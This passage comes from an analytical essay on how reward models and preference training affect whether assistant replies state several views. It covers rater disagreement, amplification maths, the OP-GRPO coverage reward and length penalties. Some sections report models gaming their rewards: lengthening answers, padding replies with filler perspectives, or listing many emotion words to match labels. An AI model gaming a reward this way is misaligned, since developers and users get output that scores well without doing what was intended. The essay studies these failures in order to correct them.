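Automated raters can instead favor hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had rated replies to questions about images. In pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "likely" and "suggests", as the rejected ones. Training on these ratings might make an assistant hedge more. Whether training discourages hedging therefore depends on the rater, and either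 effect may leave unchanged how many views the assistant's replies cover.

The bias towards length is more consistent, though its size varies between datasets. In MultiPref, greater length had a strength of 0.30 to 0.37 among human raters and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, far more than any confidence-related trait in the Chatbot Arena data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that in an older Anthropic dataset, the replies people chose averaged only about three words longer than those they rejected.

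A reward model that prefers longer replies may be responding to their length or to the extra information they usually contain. To separate such effects, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a reply to make it longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, then rewrote it again without that feature, so that both versions had gone through the same process. Four reward models and three LLM judges scored the pairs, and the study collected three human judgments on each pair.

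Vagueness, which the researchers defined as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, produced some of the worst results. If the question is about the benefits of exercise, a specific reply might explain that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague reply might say that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. On pairs of vague and specific replies, the reward models' scores went against the majority's preference more than half the time, usually because the vague reply scored higher.

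The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Some of the bias probably came from the training data. For example, when only one of two replies in that data was a list, the human raters chose the list 65.5% of the time.

This result doesn't fit the claim that reward models favor decisive replies. A reward model with this bias might well give a high score to "Style, budget, occasion and personal taste all matter", which mentions four topics but gives no perspective on any of them. But the vagueness test used questions about research on language processing, so nobody has shown that these reward models would also favor vague replies to the tax question.

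The researchers reduced the bias by retraining the reward models on extra pairs in which a vague reply always lost. The models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their performance on a general test of reward models hardly changed. A reward model retrained this way might also learn to treat short replies that state several views as vague. To help prevent this, a developer could add pairs in which "Silver costs less, but gold doesn't tarnish" beats the list of topics.

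### When raters disagree

Reward models might also lose views if their training ignores disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs of replies on which raters chose different replies and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

These figures do not measure the share of contested questions. The researchers read a sample of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, and several categories could apply to the same pair.

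| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the reply should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| More than one valid reading of the task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the reply should be | 10% | 10% |

The other four categories concern refusals. None of the ten involves a dispute over values like the one about taxes. In one MultiPref pair, the user wanted an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, and the raters differed over how technical it should be, though they presumably agreed about what the thought experiment is. The dataset includes the necklace pair as an example of disagreement about length. Neither reply recommended a metal, so the raters can't have been choosing between gold and silver.

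Raters can also agree on which reply to a contested question is better. If four raters all favor higher taxes on the wealthy, they may all choose the reply that argues for higher taxes, and the pair will show no disagreement. Rater disagreement is therefore a poor guide to when an assistant should give several views.

Disagreement among raters still matters for training. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs of replies from each dataset. One model, trained on the combined 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when some raters clearly preferred one reply and others clearly preferred the other. The model confidently favored one reply even when the raters had reached no consensus.

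An obvious remedy is to train on every rater's vote instead of the majority's. This made the reward models less extreme on all pairs, but no better at distinguishing disputed pairs from the rest.

With the instructions from a common benchmark, an LLM judge also named a winner about as often when MultiPref raters diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when raters diverged (57.3% against 64.6%). Naming a winner isn't always a mistake, because one reply may be better for most people. But if a judge does so equally often in both cases, its decision to name one doesn't show when many users would have chosen the other reply.

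In one of the paper's tests, a judge scored replies to prompts that had more than one reasonable interpretation. Replies that gave several possible answers averaged 8.48 out of ten, while those that asked the user for clarification averaged 6.94. This is the opposite of what one would expect if judges generally penalized replies with more than one answer. However, the prompts were ambiguous, like the question about the largest US state, so the result may not carry over to disputed questions such as euthanasia.

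### Reward models that predict disagreement

The single number that an ordinary reward model gives a reply can't show whether raters agreed about it. Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of rewards instead. One version predicts a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply, with a larger σ when raters are likely to disagree. The difference between the rewards of two replies then has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of

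σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for the fact that a rater will judge two similar replies alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. Training adjusts the predictions until they match the shares of raters who gave each verdict.

Suppose the two necklace replies have the same mean reward and ρ is zero. If each standard deviation is 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of raters will declare a tie. If each is 1, it predicts that 28% will declare a tie, 36% will prefer one reply, and 36% will prefer the other. Each 36% includes the 14% of all raters who clearly prefer that reply. An ordinary reward model would give the replies equal scores in both cases, so its scores wouldn't show whether raters were indifferent or divided.

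On MultiPref, this model predicted which reply raters would choose about as well as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%), but it was better at finding disputed pairs. Given one strongly disputed pair and one other pair, it rated the disputed one as more divisive 61.5% of the time. The ordinary model did so 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 64.8%.

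These detectors are still weak. The researchers suggest using them to remove disputed pairs from training or to treat those pairs differently, but they didn't train an assistant this way. Most of the flagged pairs would probably involve disputes about length or format.

Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem. If raters are split between "silver" and "gold", removing the pair prevents it from training the assistant to favor silver, but doesn't train the assistant to mention both metals. To do that, the developer has to include candidate replies that state both views and make sure they score well.

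### How optimization magnifies a small preference

The mathematical part of the argument is its strongest. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer "silver" and 45% prefer "gold", and that the reward model learns these shares exactly. The difference in reward is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the assistant initially gives each answer half the time and the drift penalty τ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "silver" by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The assistant then says "silver" 88% of the time, although only 55% of raters prefer it.

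Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived the general rule for two replies. After training, the probability of a reply is proportional to

π_ref × p^(1/τ)

where π_ref is its probability under the reference model and p is the share of raters who prefer it. They report that developers typically set τ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to the 10th power or higher. With an 80/20 split and τ at 0.1, the minority's choice would appear about once in a million replies.

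A view can also disappear without amplification, because the drift penalty keeps rare replies rare. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case in which the reference model outputs "silver" 99% of the time and raters are evenly split. The trained model will still output "silver" 99% of the time. Experiments with two small models, now old, showed that training could discard minority preferences in this way.

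Amplification isn't always harmful. If 55% of raters choose the better of two explanations and the rest choose the worse one by mistake, an assistant that nearly always writes the better one is an improvement. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the older Anthropic dataset they used, and much of that may have been random error. But the same calculation applies whether raters disagree because some made a mistake or because some reasonably prefer gold.

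The researchers' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the drift penalty into two parts. One keeps the assistant close to the reference model, and the other rewards variety, with its own weight α. If the assistant starts from an even split between answers, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to p^(1/α). With α at 1, the assistant would say "silver" 55% of the time, matching the raters. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, settings between α = 1 and standard training worked best, because too much variety reduced reply quality.

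But all these formulas describe how often a model gives each reply, not how many views a reply contains. An assistant that says "silver" to 55% of buyers and "gold" to the rest achieves distributional pluralism, even though each buyer sees only one view.

The same amplification can also favor replies that cover several views. Suppose a third reply gives the case for both metals, the assistant starts by writing each of the three replies equally often, and τ is again 0.1. The table shows the results for two invented scores for the third reply.

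| Reply | Reward | Share after training | Reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver only | 0.20 | 26% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Gold only | 0.00 | 4% | 0.00 | 9% |
| Both metals | 0.30 | 71% | 0.10 | 24% |

Optimization makes the reply with both views the usual answer if raters like it slightly better than "silver", and uncommon if they like it slightly less. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states more generally that stronger optimization makes a trait more common if the trait is overrepresented among the replies with high rewards. Because optimization magnifies the reward model's preference, whether training penalizes covering several views depends on whether the reward model prefers one view or several.

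### Pooled ratings and personal ratings

PARETO's average ratings give a rough idea of which way that preference goes on political questions. Raters on the side of a one-sided reply give it 0.06 more than the balanced reply, and the others give it 0.21 less. The one-sided reply therefore gets the higher average only if more than 0.21 / (0.06 + 0.21), or about 78%, of raters are on its side. This is the same percentage as the accuracy an assistant would need when guessing a user's side.

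Raters in a large pool seldom agree that much on a disputed issue, so a reward model that learned these averages would usually score the balanced reply higher. Optimization would then make balanced replies more common. This is the best reason to doubt that preference training generally penalizes covering several views.

The threshold would be lower on issues where one side especially dislikes balance, such as abortion. The 26% drop in conservative readers' approval on abortion is a loss of about 0.19 if their approval started at the overall average of 0.74. If the other side still gained 0.21, the threshold for the conservative argument would be only 52% of raters.

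How a developer collects ratings may matter even more. The 78% figure assumes that the reward model learns from scores, but in a simple comparison even a slight preference counts as a full vote. In the worst case, everyone who agrees with a one-sided reply chooses it over the balanced one, and everyone on the other side chooses the balanced reply. The one-sided reply then wins whenever its supporters are a majority.

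With a 55/45 split, the same training as in the necklace example would produce the one-sided reply 88% of the time, even though raters would give it a lower average rating than the balanced reply (about 0.62 versus about 0.69). In this case, preference training would penalize covering several views.

This worst case is probably too pessimistic, because some people prefer a balanced reply to one that takes their side. If only 70% of a view's supporters chose the one-sided reply, about 71% of people would have to support that view for the reply to win. PARETO didn't include such comparisons, so the true figure is unknown. Developers who train on simple comparisons could measure it by asking people to choose between one-sided and balanced replies. They could also give more weight to clear preferences than to slight ones, since MultiPref and similar datasets already record the difference.

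Fitting the reward to each user removes the opposing raters. If an assistant learns only from a conservative user's ratings, the conservative argument wins by 0.06, and the liberal argument wins by the same margin with a liberal user. On contested questions, personalization could therefore mean that nobody reads the other side, even though people often propose it as a way to respect differing values.

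So far, knowing a few of a person's ratings has barely helped predict what they will choose. In the PRISM data, where participants had a median of six conversations, Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11 points. But an assistant that remembers months of conversation would have much more information about its user, and a user's position on taxes may be easier to learn than their taste in replies.

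### Models before and after training

If preference training removed views from replies, models should state fewer views after it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compared models before and after training, though the models are now old. The researchers asked two versions of a small Llama 2 model 434 short yes-or-no questions on disputed topics. One was the pretrained version, and the other was the chat version, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They collected five replies per question from each version, and GPT-4 labeled every reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

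The pretrained model mostly answered yes or no. Training made the chat model answer "both" much more often and cover more views in each reply, and average length rose from 37 words to 412. Training also made replies to the same question more alike, raising their average word overlap from 0.17 to 0.36.

The researchers also used another set of open-ended questions to check what had been lost. When the pretrained model's reply contained information missing from the chat model's reply, the pretrained model's reply was usually unhelpful. This suggests that much of the lost variety would not have helped users, although a judge's helpfulness rating might not reflect the value of an unusual opinion.

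Preference training may not have caused the additional views. The chat model had also learned from example replies, and the study didn't separate the effects of the two stages. Even without further training, the pretrained model gave longer and more balanced answers when its prompt included a few examples of good replies. The label "both" is also a loose measure, since it covers a reply with one weak reason for each side as well as a thorough one. But the comparison shows that a model can go through preference training and still state more views per reply than before.

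It also shows the drawback for a user who wanted a direct answer, because the reply had about eleven times as many words. If reward models favor length, training may produce coverage mainly as a by-product of long replies. A developer who later shortens the replies could then lose the additional views along with the padding.

### Whether anything else restores lost views

Developers train models on more than human preferences, contrary to the assumption in the last step of the argument. They also train models to follow written rules, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both call for balance on questions where values differ. Zhang and colleagues note that developers also instruct many assistants not to answer only one interpretation of an ambiguous prompt. Some training methods reward what happens later in a conversation, so mentioning an alternative early could be worthwhile.

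Political pressure works in the same direction. In July 2025, the White House required AI systems bought from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral". Stray and colleagues report that companies responded by tuning their models against various neutrality tests.

A second reward can reverse the effect of preferences. Suppose the one-sided reply to the tax question scores 0.20 higher than the balanced one and τ is 0.1, so the assistant gives the balanced reply only 12% of the time. If the developer adds a reward of 0.30 for any reply that states both sides, the balanced reply leads by 0.10, and training amplifies that lead into a 73% share. With an added reward of 0.50, the share would be 95%.

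This works only where the developer has a rule and a reliable way to check it. According to Stray and colleagues, the companies' own tests cover only the difference between American liberals and conservatives, and don't use human evaluations. Such tests would probably detect a one-sided reply about taxes, but not one about gold necklaces or a political dispute in another country. Preferences are therefore most likely to decide the outcome on everyday questions, where a missing view usually does less harm.

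### Which replies lose

Preference training can penalize covering several views under some conditions, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it generally does. The form of the reply matters more than the number of views it covers. The table applies this evidence to the six short replies to the necklace question.

| Reply | Likely effect of preference training |
|---|---|
| "I can't choose a gift for someone I don't know." | Penalized. Raters mark down refusals. |
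| "It depends on the person." | Penalized by most raters as evasive, though some LLM judges reward hedges. |
| "Does she usually wear gold or silver?" | Probably penalized. An LLM judge scored clarifying questions below replies with several answers. |
| "Silver, because it costs less." | Mixed. Its confidence helps, but its length counts against it. |
| "Buyers split two ways", with a reason for each metal | No general penalty for the two views, but it may lose to a longer reply. |
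| "Silver, because it costs less. The main case for gold is that it doesn't tarnish." | Unknown. It is confident and covers both views, but it is short. |

The 356-word reply in MultiPref has an advantage over all six because of its length, even though it leaves the buyer to decide. A developer who wants short replies with several views therefore has to both reward coverage and correct for length. The last reply in the table is the most useful to the buyer, but none of these studies tested it.

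## Answering first, then briefly giving the other views

A reply that recommends silver and then gives the main case for gold follows a pattern that suits many other questions. The first sentence answers the question or says how opinion divides, and each main alternative then gets one line with its reason. There is no introduction, list of factors or closing summary. For the necklace question, 23 words are enough:

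> I'd choose silver because it costs less and suits most outfits. Gold doesn't tarnish, though, and is the better choice if she already wears it.

The tax question needs 41:

> People disagree, mainly about fairness and the effect on the economy. Supporters of higher taxes on the wealthy argue that the wealthy can best afford to pay and that great fortunes bring too much political power. Opponents argue that people are entitled to what they earn and that higher taxes discourage investment.

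This reply covers all four perspectives in the earlier example, because each line gives two reasons for the same answer.

Whether the opening should pick an answer depends on why the question has several. If the answer depends on the user's circumstances but one option suits most people, as with the necklace, the opening should pick that option. If the question is about values, the opening should say how opinion divides, unless the user has asked for one side. If the evidence is unsettled, the opening should give the best estimate, and the lines below it should give the rival ones. A settled question, such as whether the earth is flat, needs only the opening sentence.

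An opening that doesn't pick an answer still has to be informative. Readers learn more from being told that the two sides disagree "mainly about fairness and about the effect on the economy" than from "This is a complex issue," which would fit almost any question.

The layout probably helps too. In interviews for CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, a study of people who get news from chatbots, users praised short bullet points under clear headings. But they were comparing chatbots with cluttered news sites and search pages, so the interviews don't show that users want a line for every alternative.

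### Training a model to state several views

Describing the format in the model's instructions may not achieve much by itself. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of instruction on models that are now old. Telling them to reflect diverse values didn't reliably improve coverage of those values, and the replies often fell into a rigid pattern of "On one hand" and "on the other".

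Training can reward coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic describe one such method, OP-GRPO, in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They calculate the reward by comparing each reply with a list of reference perspectives, instead of learning it from people's choices between replies.

Fu and colleagues call these human reference perspectives, but a language model generated them. They come from ValuePrism, a dataset of values, rights and duties that might matter in everyday situations, described in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023). People then checked a tenth of the dataset, and all three annotators marked 91% of the entries as good. When asked to add anything missing, they made suggestions only 0.35% of the time. This low rate doesn't show that the lists were complete, because approving a plausible argument is much easier than noticing a missing one.

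More than half of the 31,028 situations also had at least one redundant perspective. Fu and colleagues removed the paraphrases and dropped situations with only one or two perspectives left. Where three or four remained, a language model wrote more to bring the total to five, and annotators reviewed and lightly edited them. Every situation therefore has at least five perspectives, whether or not there are five good ones, and a model trained on this data gets no examples of questions with a single reasonable answer. It might well learn to invent alternatives for such questions, such as whether tall people should be banned from sports. A developer training the answer-first format would need to add settled questions whose answers include no alternatives.

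To score a reply, OP-GRPO has to recognize a reference perspective even when the reply words it differently. It uses a sentence transformer, a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. OP-GRPO matches reply sentences to references one to one, so that two paraphrases can't both match the same reference. It first masks common words from the question, which would otherwise make all the sentences look alike, and finds the most similar pair of reply sentence and reference. It then sets that pair aside and repeats the search until no remaining pair has a similarity of at least 0.70.

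Suppose a reply to the tax question contains both "The wealthy can spare the money" and "Rich people can afford to pay more." Only one of these sentences can match the reference about ability to pay. The other does not add to coverage unless it is similar enough to a different reference.

In a test on human-written paraphrases, the matcher found all the right pairs 94.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the best of four small language models. But paraphrases are a fairly easy case. A sentence transformer may also give a high similarity to "Higher taxes discourage investment" and "Higher taxes don't discourage investment", which share most of their words. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written comments on proposed US regulations, guards against this by having a language model label each pair as the same, related, opposing or different, and counting only "the same" as a match.

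### The reward and the updates

OP-GRPO adds three rewards together:

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage is calculated from the one-to-one matches. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the reply divided by the total number it lists, so paraphrases lower it. The format reward is up to 0.2 for following the required layout. The highest possible total is 2.

During training, the first two rewards rise in steps. For example, coverage of 0.6 earns 1.2 and coverage of 0.8 or more earns the full 1.5, so a model that has stated four of five perspectives gets no extra reward for adding the fifth.

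The algorithm that uses these rewards, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several replies to the same prompt. Each reply gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it is than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four replies to the tax question. One covers two of the four reference perspectives, two cover three, and one covers all four. None contains paraphrases, and all have a perfect layout. Their rewards are 1.4, 1.7, 1.7 and 2.0. The mean is 1.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the reply with four perspectives more likely and the one with two less likely. As in ordinary preference training, a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

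Before this stage, the model learns from 16,000 examples to write replies in two parts, a list of perspectives followed by a prose summary for the user. In OP-GRPO, the coverage reward depends only on the list, and no reward depends on whether the summary answers the question. One sample summary begins with the claim that playing video games when there is no work to do "can be seen through a variety of lenses".

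To train the answer-first format, a developer would have to calculate coverage from the text that users read and add a reward for the opening. An LLM judge could read only the first sentence and identify the answer it gives or the disagreement it describes. The developer would reward an opening that picks an answer to the necklace question, or one that describes the disagreement over taxes without picking a side.

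### Results and the comparison with Modular Pluralism

Fu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and used a second model to estimate the probability that a reply expresses each reference perspective. The first column of scores below shows the average of these estimates as a percentage. The second shows the share of opinion groups whose views the replies represented, according to an LLM judge, on the 60 questions used for OvertonScore.

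| Model | ValuePrism situations | OvertonScore questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 16.6 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted for several views | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

In Modular Pluralism, the system that Feng and colleagues built, six small "community" models each comment on the question, and a main model combines their comments into a reply. The community models were trained on news or social media from the left, center and right. In the original experiments, both human annotators and GPT-4 tended to find these replies more pluralistic than those from a single model prompted for diverse views. A developer can add a missing community without retraining the main model, which is useful when the main model belongs to another company. But every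 question requires running seven models, and communities chosen for their politics may add little to the answer when the question isn't political, such as one about necklaces.

On the ValuePrism situations, the model trained with OP-GRPO scored 19% higher than Modular Pluralism. The comparison favors the trained model because its training data and the test came from the same dataset, so it had learned what kinds of perspectives to expect, including the many "rights" and "duties". On the OvertonScore questions, it did worse than Modular Pluralism. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.428 after the same training, which beat Modular Pluralism but not GPT-5.4. Rewarding coverage increases it, but much of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

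The scores in the second column aren't comparable with the ones Poole-Dayan and colleagues got from people. Fu and colleagues told the judge to check whether a reply contained a clear perspective matching a person's opinion, not whether the whole reply represented that person. This test is fairer to replies with several views, but it makes high scores easier to reach.

The OP-GRPO reward had no length penalty, and replies could run to 8,000 tokens. Their length still leveled off when the uniqueness reward was included, but without it they kept growing as the model padded them to increase coverage. After training, the summaries averaged 327 tokens, or roughly 250 words, up from 162 tokens before. That is much shorter than Modular Pluralism's average of 784, but about four times as long as the answer-first format allows.

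### Adding a length penalty

Answers can grow quickly when the reward doesn't penalize length. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports this result from removing the length penalty in training on general questions, and attributes the growth to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount for each word:

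score = coverage − λ × number of words

Suppose a question has five reasonable perspectives. One reply covers three of them in 60 words, and another covers all five in 240. The short reply wins if

0.6 − 60λ > 1 − 240λ

which is true when λ is greater than 0.4/180, or about 0.0022 per word. The threshold depends on how much coverage is worth. With OP-GRPO's steps, the two replies earn 1.2 and 1.5 for coverage, so the difference is only 0.3 and the threshold falls to about 0.0017.

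Ideally, though, the model would state all five perspectives in far fewer words. The table also includes a 90-word reply that states all five and a 10-word reply that states only one.

| Reply | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.003 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words, one perspective | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 60 words, three perspectives | 0.54 | 0.42 | −0.60 |
| 90 words, five perspectives | 0.91 | 0.73 | −0.80 |
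| 240 words, five perspectives | 0.76 | 0.28 | −3.80 |

A moderate penalty favors the 90-word reply, while a very high one favors the reply with a single perspective. If a question has n perspectives, stating one more raises coverage by 1/n, so adding it in w words is worthwhile only if the per-word penalty λ is less than 1/(n × w). With five perspectives and λ at 0.003, the limit is about 67 words, so the model should add a 15-word line but not a 90-word paragraph.

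GRPO can reinforce only replies that the model writes. If no reply in the group states five perspectives in 90 words, training at λ = 0.003 will favor the 60-word reply and may teach the model to leave views out. It makes sense to teach the short format with example replies first, so that brief replies with good coverage appear often enough for training to reinforce them.

A strict word limit can cause a similar problem. *DLER* (2025) examined training in which replies above a target length received no reward. On many prompts, all 16 replies exceeded the limit, so the model couldn't learn which was best. Easier prompts with short answers then dominated the training, and replies settled at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000. On contested questions, the easy prompts would probably be those with only two perspectives. A model that learned mainly from them might give two perspectives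 even when there were five.

A gentler option is to penalize only lengths outside a set range. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) did this when training models to imitate users, with a penalty that grew steadily outside the range up to a maximum. If the first 60 words carry no penalty, the 60-word reply still beats the 240-word one when λ exceeds 0.0022, but the 10-word reply no longer gains anything from being shorter. However, the maximum has to be high enough. The paper used 0.25 in one setting and 0.40 in another. In this example, a maximum of 0.25 would leave the 240-word reply with at least 0.75, so it would beat the 60-word reply's 0.6 however large λ was.

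Developers can also limit the number of perspectives instead of the number of words. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the model earns a reward for each valid answer in a single reply. If it may give only three answers and five are valid, it gets the highest reward by giving three different valid ones. This discourages filler perspectives, but every valid answer earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor the most important ones. A reply about taxes could leave out the effect on investment and include a minor objection about paperwork. Rewarding the main perspectives more would help.

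### Padding, token mentions and readers who stop early

Rewarding a model for coverage can also encourage it to pad answers with extra perspectives. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model trained to name the emotions shown in videos. The model began listing large numbers of emotion words because each one was another chance to match the correct labels. The researchers responded by penalizing the number of emotion words it listed.

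OP-GRPO's sample reply about video games is similar. It lists ten perspectives, but this test situation has only five reference perspectives, so at least half of the ten can't have matched and validity is at most 0.5. Three of the ten, about autonomy, a right to leisure and a right to privacy, make much the same point, that people may spend their free time as they like. Another is a duty to put work first, which is odd because the user said there was no work to do.

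Uniqueness doesn't prevent this, because a fringe view can be completely different from all the others. A developer could replace coverage in the reward with a score that also takes validity into account:

F = 2 × coverage × validity / (coverage + validity)

A reply that covers all five reference perspectives and adds five unsupported ones has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5, so its F is 0.67. A reply that gives only four of the five has an F of 0.89. F also penalizes good arguments that are missing from the reference list, so people should review the unmatched perspectives that models often give and add the good ones.

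A reply can also mention a view without presenting it fairly. "Some people prefer gold" shouldn't count as covering that view because it gives no reason, but even including the reasons may not be enough. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, with arguments about free speech, education, safety and the university's reputation, and rated its balance at 6.46 out of 7. After a long chain of AI rewrites, the text still contained all four kinds of argument, but readers rated its balance at only 4.46 and gave more importance to safety. Short replies have little room for such differences in emphasis, but a few words can still favor one side. "No: some claim that it might discourage investment" is a much weaker case than "No: higher taxes discourage investment."

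The format's main weakness is that some people read only the first sentence. In *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used search pages with an AI answer at the top. They looked about four times as long at the part visible without scrolling as at the rest, although it made up 44% of the page. The study excluded political topics, and participants may have stopped once they found what they needed. People who want to compare several views might read further.

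Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked 59 people's eye and mouse movements while they read chatbot replies. On average, people paid most attention to the early part of a reply. They reached the end of short replies quickly and often reread them, but they moved through long ones more slowly, and some barely read the reply at all.

The best argument for keeping replies short is that many people don't read to the end. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* reports a study in which the median reader scrolled through 30% of the AI answer. At that rate, someone would see 72 words of a 240-word reply, or one and a half of its five perspectives if they were equally long. The same person could probably read all of a 60-word reply that gave three perspectives.

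The opening still has to work for people who read nothing else. The necklace reply could begin "Silver, unless she usually wears gold." The reply about taxing the wealthy could begin "Supporters say the wealthy can best afford to pay, while opponents say higher taxes discourage investment." That is better than "People disagree, mainly about fairness and about the effect on the economy," which isn't misleading but gives no reasons. The rest then only needs to add the points about political power and entitlement, so the whole reply can be shorter than the first version.

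Training on how people read might help too. Chang and colleagues used mouse movements to predict which replies people preferred, then trained small models on the predictions. The models' replies became about 11% shorter, and an LLM judge rated them higher. Training on predictions made from the text alone produced a smaller improvement and hardly changed the length. The researchers didn't measure how many views the replies covered, so the shorter replies may have left some out.

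### Measuring success and testing recall

Coverage per 100 words is a good first measure if replies must also reach a minimum coverage. The 41-word tax reply scores 2.4. The 60-word reply with three of five perspectives scores 1.0, and the 240-word reply with all five scores 0.4.

Another approach is to compare each reply with the shortest one that would be good enough. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) counted how many characters each reply added to that minimal answer. Across 76 models and 304 prompts, the typical excess was about ten times as large for some models as for others. The prompts had simple answers, such as the capital of Australia. To use this method on contested questions, people would first have to agree on the shortest reply that gives every main view fairly.

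Developers should also report validity, using reference perspectives that real people have put forward. *DOCKET* takes them from about a dozen public comments on each regulation and merges similar arguments before comparing them with the model's. Such a list is less likely to include arguments that nobody makes, but a dozen comments can easily miss a minority view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the reference set vary between groups, which would help with questions on which views differ between countries.

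Developers also need new approval ratings from people on each side, since PARETO's replies didn't use this format. They should report the two sides' ratings separately, because the average can be good even when one side strongly dislikes the replies. They should also ask people to choose between replies side by side, which PARETO didn't do.

None of this shows what readers remember, but researchers could test that by adapting an experiment from *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026). In that experiment, 100 people each had three minutes to read a document and then answered ten multiple-choice questions about it from memory.

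For the tax question, one group could read only the case for higher taxes, another could read the answer-first reply, and a third could read a 240-word reply with the same perspectives. A fourth group should read nothing, because many people already know some of the arguments. Readers should be free to stop whenever they like, since requiring them to read for three minutes would hide that some people read only the opening. They should also write down the reasons they remember before seeing any multiple-choice options, which could remind them of arguments or let them guess.

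Researchers would then count how many perspectives each person recalled, especially from the side that person opposes. They could also ask whether informed people disagree about the question, to see if the opening had made it seem settled. If 40% of one group and 60% of another could recall an opposing argument, a test with 100 people in each group would detect the difference about four times in five. If the answer-first group recalled as many opposing arguments as the group given the 240-word reply, the longer reply's extra words would be hard to justify.

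## Offering more afterwards, or asking first

The answer-first format puts every main view into one message, but an assistant can also spread them over several. It might answer and then offer the rest, as in "Silver, because it costs less. Would you like the case for gold?" Or it might ask "Does she usually wear gold or silver?" and recommend a metal once it knows. Both designs keep the first message short, which suits people who want a quick answer. But both depend on the user replying, and many users won't.

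### When a clarifying question helps

A clarifying question helps when the answer depends on something that the user knows and the assistant doesn't. For example, someone buying a gift knows what the recipient wears, and someone who asks an ambiguous question knows what they meant. Asking doesn't help with an unsettled factual question, such as when people first arrived in the Americas, because nothing the user could say would settle it.

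Asking first helps almost as little with questions of value. Suppose someone asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, and the assistant replies, "Do you care more about fairness or economic growth?" The user's answer won't reduce the disagreement among informed people. It tells the assistant only which side the user is probably on, and the easiest way to use that is to argue for that side, which gives the user a one-sided reply they didn't ask for. Asking can still help with the parts that depend on the user, such as which country's taxes they mean or whether they are preparing for a debate, but the reply should cover the same sides whatever they answer.

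Some personal questions combine both kinds, such as "Should I break up with him?", an example in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI approved of a reply that leaves the decision to the user and asks when things started to change and what felt different then. It rejected one that begins "Honestly? Yes." The assistant knows almost nothing about the relationship, so it makes sense to ask, even though the decision also depends on what the user wants from a partner.

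Even when the answer depends on circumstances, asking is often unnecessary. "Silver, unless she usually wears gold" helps the buyer as much as asking first would, and takes only one message, because the buyer can apply the condition. This works when one fact decides between two options. The answer to "What should I give my sister for her birthday?" depends on the budget and on the sister's age, interests and possessions. Even if each of these had only two possible values, the assistant would need 16 conditional answers to cover every combination, so it is better to ask.

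### The Model Spec on guessing and asking

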